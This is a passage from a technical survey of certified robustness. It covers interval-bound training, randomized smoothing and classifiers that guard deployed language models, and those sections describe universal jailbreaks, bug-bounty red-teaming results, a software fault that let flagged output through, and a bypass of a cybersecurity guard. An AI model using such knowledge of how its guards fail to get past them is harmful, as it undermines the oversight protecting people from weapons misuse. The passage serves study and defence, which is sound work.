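Such training can make a network's robustness easier to prove without changing how robust it is. For example, around x1 = 1, the two-unit network above has the same margins as a network with the single unit relu(2x1 − 1) and the margin relu(2x1 − 1) − 0.5. With a limit of 0.15, the interval bound for the single-unit network is 2 × 0.85 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is the true minimum. The two networks are equally robust there, but interval bounds can prove it only for the single-unit network. Research that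 Melis and colleagues cite found that interval training makes interval bounds tighter.

Training on linear bounds has consistently worked worse than training on intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss jump as the parameters change, which makes it harder to minimise.

Intervals also restrict the network heavily and lower its ordinary accuracy. The best recent methods therefore mix the two kinds of loss:

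loss = (1 − α) × loss on attacked images + α × interval loss.

This α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the α in α,β-CROWN. Melis and colleagues replace the first term with a penalty for departing from the answers of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. On TinyImageNet, they tried weights from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering the weight raised ordinary accuracy throughout. Certified accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly and proved to stay so) rose at first, then collapsed as the weight was lowered further.

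### The price on CIFAR-10

The table compares certified networks on CIFAR-10. The 2020 entry is from RobustBench. CC-DIST, De Palma's method, trains the network to imitate a teacher's internal features. The seven-layer network at 2/255 is from a VNN-COMP benchmark.

| Limit | Network | Unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | Entry of 2020 | 44.73% | 32.24% |
| 8/255 | CC-DIST | 55.13% | 35.52% |
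| 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| 2/255 | SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% |
| 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| 2/255 | Seven-layer network | 83.54% | 66.04% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy, 40.39%, with 54.84% accuracy on unaltered images. Its design ensures that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If every pixel changes by at most ε, the correct score can fall by at most ε and another can rise by at most ε, so a margin above 2ε proves that the prediction cannot change. The design does less well at 2/255. Among ordinary ReLU networks, certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen by less than four points since 2020, although accuracy on unaltered images has risen by about nine.

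The best uncertified network on RobustBench has far higher ordinary and robust accuracy, but it is also much larger and was trained on far more images. Melis and colleagues' teacher is a fairer comparison because it has the same architecture as their certified network. Making the network provable lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 20 points (from 73.55% to 53.69%) and accuracy under AutoAttack by about five (from 41.99% to 36.69%). At 2/255, the drops were about nine and four points.

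In return, developers know the robust accuracy of these networks almost exactly. For Melis and colleagues' network at 8/255, it lies between the certified accuracy of 35.84% and the 36.69% measured under AutoAttack. For the 2020 network, the range is 32.24% to 32.64%. If the verifier is correct, no future attack within the same perturbation set can reduce either network's accuracy below the lower figure.

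The ranking of the recent methods is less certain. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST in their own setup, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, nearly five points below De Palma's figure. They concede that more tuning or a different teacher might close part of the gap. The highest figure at 2/255 comes from a line of work that includes *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), which retrained earlier methods with their published settings to check that the gains did not simply come from different code.

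Verification is becoming a bottleneck. For the seven-layer network at 2/255, α,β-CROWN did not finish within the 1,000-second limit per image on 6.58% of the test images, so the true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62%. A wider version was more accurate on unaltered images (85.37%), but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%, with 14.33% of images undecided. Across six such networks, the undecided images alone took about 35 days of computing.

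### What a proof covers

Each of these proofs covers only one test image and its neighbourhood, so certified accuracy is still an estimate from a sample. A developer could run the verifier on each new image after deployment, but without knowing the correct class, they could prove only that the classifier's answer stays the same across the neighbourhood, not that it is correct.

Networks with few inputs allow broader proofs. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables, and its properties cover the entire permitted state space. The winner settled all 12 questions, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. But a controller's output also affects the inputs it receives next, which a proof about the network alone does not capture. A separate competition therefore verifies networks together with the systems they control (Sasaki et al.,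 2026).

A specification can also be too weak. In a benchmark on indoor robots, each property is that a classifier recognises an object when the camera moves slightly. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The usual 8/255 property, by contrast, is too strong for CIFAR-10 images whose original class people can no longer see after an attack.

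Researchers have begun to specify more realistic changes to inputs. In one benchmark, a generative model produces slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks the generator and the classifier as one network. The winning verifier settled all 72 questions, 64 of them with proofs. These proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the stated limits, but real slanted digits may look different.

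A version of the competition's specification language released in 2026 can express relations between several runs of a network or between different networks. One such relation is monotonicity, which requires that raising an input never lowers the output. A new benchmark contains 50 monotonicity properties for the ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all of them. A counterexample shows that the network violates the specification, but people still have to decide which of the two to correct.

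### Language models

Verifiers cannot prove most properties of large language models. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times the size of VGG-16, and it is a transformer, a type of network that was difficult to verify even with 76,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal called ZonoGPT for verifying large GPT models, but the competition included no such model. Randomized smoothing can also certify a classifier, without bounding each layer, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

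Even a much faster verifier would need a specification to check. "The correct class keeps the highest score" can be written as a short formula, but nobody has a formula for "the answer is harmless". Text also has no equivalent of the limit on how much each pixel may change, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it.

The competition's language benchmark tests sentence classifiers on two tasks, recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and recognising medical queries. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways and used an existing language model to turn every version into a list of numbers, 30 in the final benchmark. They then drew the smallest box around these points and asked whether a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The winner settled all 1,080 questions, proving 418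 and finding counterexamples for the other 662.

A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof covers the rewordings that the designers generated, but other rewordings might fall outside the box. The designers suggest that verified classifiers of this kind could screen the inputs to larger language systems. The proof would then apply to the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not to the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers.

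## Proving robustness by averaging over random noise

A verifier that bounds a network's outputs has to follow the calculation through every layer, so it fails on large networks. Randomized smoothing needs no access to the layers. It runs an existing classifier, called the base classifier, on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The proof uses only the share of noisy copies assigned to each class, so the base classifier can have any size and design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the guarantee that most later work uses. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet photographs.

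### The vote and the certified radius

The noise is Gaussian, so each pixel value gets its own random number from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. For an image x and a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + noise) = c is highest.

Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

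R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 99% becomes 2.326.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat" and the other 1% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16, and no change with an L2 size below 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. For comparison, changing 1,000 values by eight brightness levels out of 255 has an L2 size of about 1. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against, with a typical L2 size of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image.

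### Why any base classifier will do

If an attacker shifts the image by an L2 distance d, the noisy copies of the original and altered images form two overlapping clouds. The base classifier is the same for both, so its vote shares differ only because some images are more common in one cloud than in the other.

The defender knows only that f answers "cat" on 99% of the first cloud. The worst case is an f whose 1% of errors lies where the shift raises the frequency of images most, which is at the edge of the cloud in the direction of the shift. That worst-case classifier is linear, with a flat border at right angles to the shift. Only the position along one line then matters. The border starts 2.326 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the shift brings the centre d/σ standard deviations closer, so the share of votes for "cat" is still at least

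Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

For a shift of 1 this is Φ(0.326), or 63%. At 1.16 it reaches 50%, and "cat" can lose.

Every other base classifier with the same vote share, of any size, does at least as well. The argument also holds for any shift of size d, however the attacker found it. The defence therefore applies to any attack algorithm, but only within a single perturbation set.

Without more information about f, nobody can prove a larger radius, because for any change bigger than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares on the original image changes its answer. Earlier guarantees gave smaller radii. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) traces them back to differential privacy, a mathematical theory for protecting individuals' data, and describes a later proof of the same tight radius. In that proof, the position Φ⁻¹(p) of a class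 moves by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance.

### Estimating the vote shares

For a neural network, nobody can calculate p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A from the count. The bound is too high with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
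4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the bound is about 98.9% and the radius falls from 1.16 to 1.15. If 990 of 1,000 copies are, the bound is about 97.6% and the radius falls to 0.99.

The last step treats all the remaining votes as votes for one rival. This is safe but can waste information. If "cat" has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 5%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, but this procedure abstains. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tests confidence intervals that bound several classes at once to recover some of the lost information.

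The guarantee is probabilistic. For each image, there is a chance of up to 0.1% that the procedure returns a radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer does change. The sample size also limits the radius. If all *n* copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies that is

0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8,

so the procedure can never certify more than about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that gives the same answer to every possible image. With 10,000 copies the limit is 3.2σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million.

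A user who needs only an answer, without a radius, can use far fewer copies. The program then abstains if the votes for the two leading classes are too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Even when attackers cannot change the winning class, they can make the classifier abstain often by pushing the vote close to a tie.

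### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

The theorem covers any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if that classifier is accurate on noisy images, and ordinary networks classify such images poorly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. Denoised smoothing instead removes the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. The proof still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

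In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and an existing image classifier, without retraining either. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 71.1%, 14 points above the previous best.

Carlini and colleagues used a single denoising step instead of the usual hundreds, each of which adds a little fresh noise. Using many steps produced sharper images, but the model added invented details, sometimes from another class, and the classifier did better on the blurry single-step images. Training on many noise levels also made diffusion models better denoisers. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, a classifier was 60.1% accurate on images cleaned by a denoiser trained only on that noise level and 72.3% accurate on images cleaned by a standard diffusion model.

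Under heavy noise, even a single denoising step can produce an image that no longer shows its original class. Two later papers fine-tune the classifier to deal with this problem, in nearly opposite ways. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to select denoised images that kept their class, and trains on those. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues search for the noise that makes the denoised image hardest to classify and train on that, much as in adversarial training.

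The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four L2 radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Images tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 1,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 100 |

Each figure comes from the best noise level for that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row. The 2025 results are the highest, but with only 100 images, chance could shift each one by up to nine points either way. When Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier using Carlini's simpler recipe, they got 68%, 59%, 39% and 22%, so their own training method added one to seven points.

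In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train one network, without a separate denoiser, to represent a clean image and its noisy versions similarly. They report an average gain of 5.3% over Carlini's method on ImageNet, with 85 times less computation.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 rose from 61% in 2019 to 79.3% with Carlini's fine-tuned version. At radius 1.0, it rose from 22% to 35.5%. Using a smaller classifier and 500 test images, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 46.6% at radius 1.0 but only 69.6% at radius 0.25.

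Some papers also report the average certified radius, which is a poor measure of progress. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can make it arbitrarily large. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture gets a unanimous vote, so its certified radius on pictures of cats is 3.8σ, and raising σ raises the average without limit.

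### The cost of a certificate

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) notes that, at that rate, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. A prediction from 100 noisy copies, without a certified radius, took 0.15 seconds. Denoisers add to the computing time. Carlini's CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies a second, so 100,000 take about two minutes. Lei and colleagues found that an earlier method that denoises in many steps took 52 minutes for one ImageNet image with 10,000 copies.

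Attempts to avoid the sampling tend to weaken the proof. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trained a model to predict the vote counts used to calculate the radius, and the resulting radii were too large for about a fifth of the test images. A radius that is too large is worse than none because it implies protection that the sampling did not establish.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the network with a linear approximation around the image and sample from a simple distribution based on that approximation. They report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation, and without training on noisy images. Their confidence interval covers only the error from sampling the approximation, but the certificate also depends on how closely the approximation matches the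 real network under noise. They offer a theoretical justification for the approximation, but their figures still aren't directly comparable with results from sampling the network itself.

### More noise, less accuracy

A larger σ allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. These are Carlini's ImageNet results at each noise level, with 10,000 copies per image. The radius-0 column gives ordinary accuracy.

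| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros follow from the sampling limit. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25, the largest possible radius is 0.8.

Noise can also remove a class. Suppose one class contains every input whose first feature is within 0.5 of some value, and a second class contains everything else. At σ = 0.5, 68% of the noisy copies of an input at the centre of the first class stay inside it, so that class wins the vote. If membership also requires a second feature to be within 0.5 of some value, only 0.68², or 47%, of the copies stay inside. The class then loses the vote even at its centre, so the smoothed classifier never returns it. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses similar shapes and finds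 that narrow regions are especially vulnerable to this, and that the largest certifiable radius shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

Choosing σ separately for each image would help, but the attacker's change might then alter σ, and the theorem assumes that σ stays fixed. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this with two smoothed networks. The first chooses σ and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. The second classifies the image using that σ and certifies a radius for its classification. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two error probabilities add up. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

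The result is a compromise between noise levels. On ImageNet, this system certified 48.0% of images at radius 1.0 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. At those radii, Carlini's classifier certified 52.4% and 0% with σ fixed at 0.5, and 37.4% and 24.0% with σ fixed at 1.0.

### What an L2 certificate covers in another norm

If each of *n* pixel values may change by up to ε, the total change can have an L2 size of up to ε√n. A guarantee for L2 radius R therefore covers all of these L-infinity changes only if ε is at most R/√n. For CIFAR-10, a limit of 2/255 requires a radius of 0.43. Carlini's fine-tuned smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 65.5% at radius 0.5 and an accuracy of 91.2% on unaltered images. The best network certified by output bounds at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 66.04% and an accuracy of 83.54% on unaltered images. Smoothing gives almost the same certified accuracy and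 much better accuracy on unaltered images, but it used a far larger classifier with additional training data, and its guarantee is probabilistic.

At 8/255 the required radius is 1.74, and the comparison reverses. The two-stage system of Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at 1.75, while SortNet certified 40.39% at 8/255 through its design. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, so even 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ would need to be at least 1.6, more than the full range from black to white.

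Higher resolution doesn't solve this. Averaging each four-by-four block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a larger picture tolerates a larger σ and can have a larger L2 radius. But the L2 size of a fixed change per pixel also grows by a factor of four, so the larger radius doesn't cover a larger change per pixel.

An L2 certificate does not cover all L-infinity attacks of the same numerical size, which readers can easily miss. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the two at matching sizes and includes this warning.

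### Patches and text

Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm, but the same kind of proof works with other random changes and with discrete data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies it to an attacker who changes labels in the training data. Defenses against patches and changes to text hide most of the input for each vote, so that most votes don't involve the part the attacker changed.

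To defend against a patch, the defender can run the base classifier on one narrow vertical band of the image at a time and count each answer as a vote. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so there are 32 bands 4 pixels wide, one starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. If the vote is 25 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", the attacker can change at most 8 votes, so "cat" still wins by at least 17 to 13. With these sizes, the patch cannot change the result if the leading class is ahead by more than 16 votes. Because the defender counts every band, the proof requires no sampling and has no probability of error. It covers a single patch up to 5 pixels wide, with any content and anywhere in the image. It does not cover faint changes to the whole image, which affect every band.

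For text, *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes tokens at random and measures the radius in edits, where one edit inserts, deletes or replaces a token. In a simple version of the argument, the deletion rate is fixed at 90%. If the attacker makes one edit, there is a 90% chance that random deletion removes the affected token anyway, leaving the same text as it would have without the edit. After *r* edits, the winning class can lose at most 1 − 0.9^r of the vote. A class with 99% keeps its majority for up to six edits, since 0.99 − (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 0.52. The base classifier has to work from about a tenth of the text, which is easier with a long document than with a short message, so *AdaptDel* uses a higher deletion rate for longer texts.

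Masking replaces random tokens with a blank marker and keeps their positions. The same reasoning then covers an attacker who replaces tokens, but not one who inserts or deletes them, because insertions and deletions change the length of the text no matter which tokens the defender masks. *AdaptDel* was 372% faster than RanMASK, an earlier masking method, but still needed about 4,000 samples to certify a text.

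Neither kind of text certificate measures changes in meaning, so a radius of six edits includes adding the word "not" but excludes a complete paraphrase.

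## Classifiers that guard deployed language models

A guard classifier is a separate classifier that reads a language model's inputs, outputs or internal states and blocks harmful exchanges. An attacker can make a dangerous request in any words or language and spread it over any number of messages, so nobody can write down a useful perturbation set for a conversation. Developers instead specify the content they want to block, such as detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon, and train the guard classifier to recognise it.

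If H is the category of forbidden content, the guard's specification is

guard(e) = "block" for every exchange e whose content is in H, and "allow" for every other exchange.

This covers every phrasing, including those the developers never thought of, but only one subject. A guard against chemical weapons is not meant to stop requests for malware. Because no formula defines which exchanges belong to H, a verifier has no formal property to prove, so all the evidence about guards comes from testing.

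### Training a guard from written rules

The best-documented guards come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works on the vast majority of questions in a subject. A non-expert trying to make a weapon needs reliable, detailed answers to many questions. An attacker with a 60% chance of a usable answer at each of ten steps has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting all ten. Sharma and colleagues offer a similar calculation as an illustration only, since it assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult.

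They train a guard as follows.

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions in each category, with both harmful and harmless answers.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or combine them with known kinds of attack, and a language model invents further attacks.
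4. The developers fine-tune a language model on the labelled examples and on a pool of harmless conversations.
5. They set the blocking threshold to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives below fixed limits.

The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because without them the guard blocks too many harmless questions close to the forbidden subject. Developers cover a new subject by changing the rules and generating new data.

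The first generation had two classifiers. One read the user's input. The other read the model's output as it was generated and, after each token, estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed the threshold, the system stopped the answer, though the user had already seen the words shown up to that point.

### Two versions of the first generation

The two best-known results from 2025 come from different systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic opened to outside testers, offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. When Sharma and colleagues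 required detail similar to an unguarded model's, the most successful tester got six answers across all reports. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

The second system had smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of automated attacks built from techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the same language model without guards. Across 5,000 conversations from ordinary traffic, it raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. It increased computation by 23.7%.

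The 2025 paper therefore reports thousands of hours of human testing for an impractical guard and automated tests for a practical one. Anthropic later wrote in a summary that a bounty programme for the first generation had produced one universal jailbreak.

One report in the original programme had also looked like a complete success, but it resulted from a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A guard's security depends on the surrounding software as well as on the classifier.

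### Scoring the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described a second generation of the system. Further testing had found weaknesses in the first, partly because its output classifier assessed answers without the questions. An answer such as "Forty minutes, then let it cool" could be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. The new system replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the answer in that context. It used a larger model for outputs than the first system did, which increased the computation needed for guarding by 50%.

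To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front. It screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which makes the decision. The first stage can afford many false positives, because a flag leads only to a second check. If running the larger classifier on one exchange costs 1 unit, the smaller one costs about 1/3, and about 10% of traffic reaches the second stage. The average cost is

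1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. With a more efficient second-stage model and faster software as well, this design cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage detects the topic of a conversation rather than an attempted jailbreak.

### Probes on the model's internal activations

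Since most of the remaining cost was in the first stage, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with something almost free. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. At token t, its estimate that the exchange is harmful is

p(t) = σ(W · ψ(t) + b),

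where ψ(t) contains the activations from all layers, W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is the logistic function. This is the same kind of linear classifier that can separate handwritten 3s from 7s, applied to activations instead of pixels.

The guarded model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a network with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, that is

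2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

A single odd token can produce a very high score in a harmless conversation. In training, the researchers therefore average the raw scores z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b over the last M tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M.

They found that averaging over M = 16 tokens worked best. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each. Without smoothing, the probe would give a 99.97% probability of harm. Averaging the 16 scores gives (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, which corresponds to 20%. In deployment, they use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

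Training is also difficult because the label describes the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If two training examples share the same opening and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the opening. The researchers avoid this by weighting the loss at each token in proportion to exp(z̄(t)/τ), where z̄(t) is the smoothed score and τ is a constant they set to 1. A position with a smoothed score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Treating the opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

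On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the larger second-stage one, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked better than either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. The final system therefore uses both for any exchange that the probe escalates:

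final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the final score is −0.25, so the classifier can overrule a mild alarm.

Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker has less control over a model's internal states than over its output. Those 7,000 exchanges cannot settle this, because they were a fixed set that nobody had adapted to the probe. Human testing of the complete system is better evidence.

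### Comparing the four designs

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack each design, using eight questions about weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table lists their counts, with rates and 95% intervals calculated from those counts. The amount of computation is relative to their rebuilt version of the first-generation system.

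| Design | Vulnerabilities / queries | Rate per million (95% interval) | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

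The intervals use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count when events occur independently at a constant average rate. For a count of 13, the lower limit is an average of 6.9, at which 13 or more events would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is an average of 22.2, at which 13 or fewer events would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 0.695 million queries gives an interval of 10.0 to 32.0 per million.

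The rate fell by just over half between the first two designs, but their intervals overlap almost completely. If the true rates were equal, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Combining the three newer designs, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, gives stronger evidence of a drop. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large in favour of the newer designs would occur about 4% of the time.

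Even that comparison is rough, because the guards protected different Claude models, and the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward before testing the last two designs. Queries are also not independent trials, since one tester may send thousands of them to try a single idea.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of testing the final system. By the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of similar work, which four people working full time would complete in under a month. Testing did miss universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version. No bounty participant got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

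The savings in computation are much clearer than the gain in robustness. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier (150/3.5). It uses about eight times less than the two-stage version (0.43/0.055), mostly because its first stage is a probe that needs almost no extra computation and escalates only about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% extra computation when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

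Anthropic also reports that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from a small sample and was measured on the 2025 chemical-weapons guard. In the like-for-like comparison, the rebuilt first-generation system had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the final design lowered refusals by about a third. The final design refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

### Most flags fall on harmless exchanges

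A refusal rate of 0.05% looks negligible, but it doesn't mean that most refusals are correct. Suppose a million exchanges contain 20 harmful ones and the guard catches all 20. It flags 0.05% of the million, or 500 exchanges, so 480 of them are harmless:

480 / 500 = 96%.

The guard in this example flags every harmful exchange and wrongly flags fewer than one in 2,000 harmless ones. Most of its flags are still false, because harmful exchanges are so rare. For half the flags to be correct, the guard could flag only 40 exchanges per million (0.004%). At the earlier flag rate of 0.38%, over 99% of the flags would be false.

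The figure of 20 is invented, and nobody outside the company can easily check the real one. The flag rate also doesn't show how many harmful exchanges the guard misses. If the guard caught only 10 of the 20, it could still flag 500 exchanges, and the developer would see the same 0.05%.

A flag is therefore weak evidence against an individual user, so its consequences should be mild enough to impose on many innocent people. It may be acceptable to block one answer, for example, but not to close an account.

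### Later guards and outside tests

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same parameters as Mythos 5 but additional guards. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners. The system card for the two models (Anthropic, 2026) lists new classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and the development of frontier AI. When one of these classifiers triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. After a false positive, the user therefore usually gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

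These guards trigger far more often than 0.05% of the time. SecurityWeek reported from early data that at least 95% of sessions ran without a fallback, so up to 5% had one. A session can contain many exchanges, but at 0.05% per exchange, even a session of 20 would have only a 1% chance of a flag.

The subjects probably explain much of the difference. Few people need detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, but programmers look for faults in software every day, and an attacker's request can look the same as a defender's. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around forbidden content, so a request has to look clearly safe to pass. It says it widened this margin for Fable 5 compared with earlier models. The company expected many false positives among biologists and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. It told Fortune (2026) that it would make its guard on frontier AI development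 visible to users, and apologised for getting the balance wrong at launch. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports an even wider margin for cybersecurity and states that some harmless uses will still be blocked.

The Fable 5 card calls breaking the cybersecurity guards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the guards without finding a universal jailbreak. But a narrower bypass of the cybersecurity guard, found by researchers at Amazon, led to a two-week suspension of the model, and Anthropic trained a new classifier against it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic says that the faults the bypass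 exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too.

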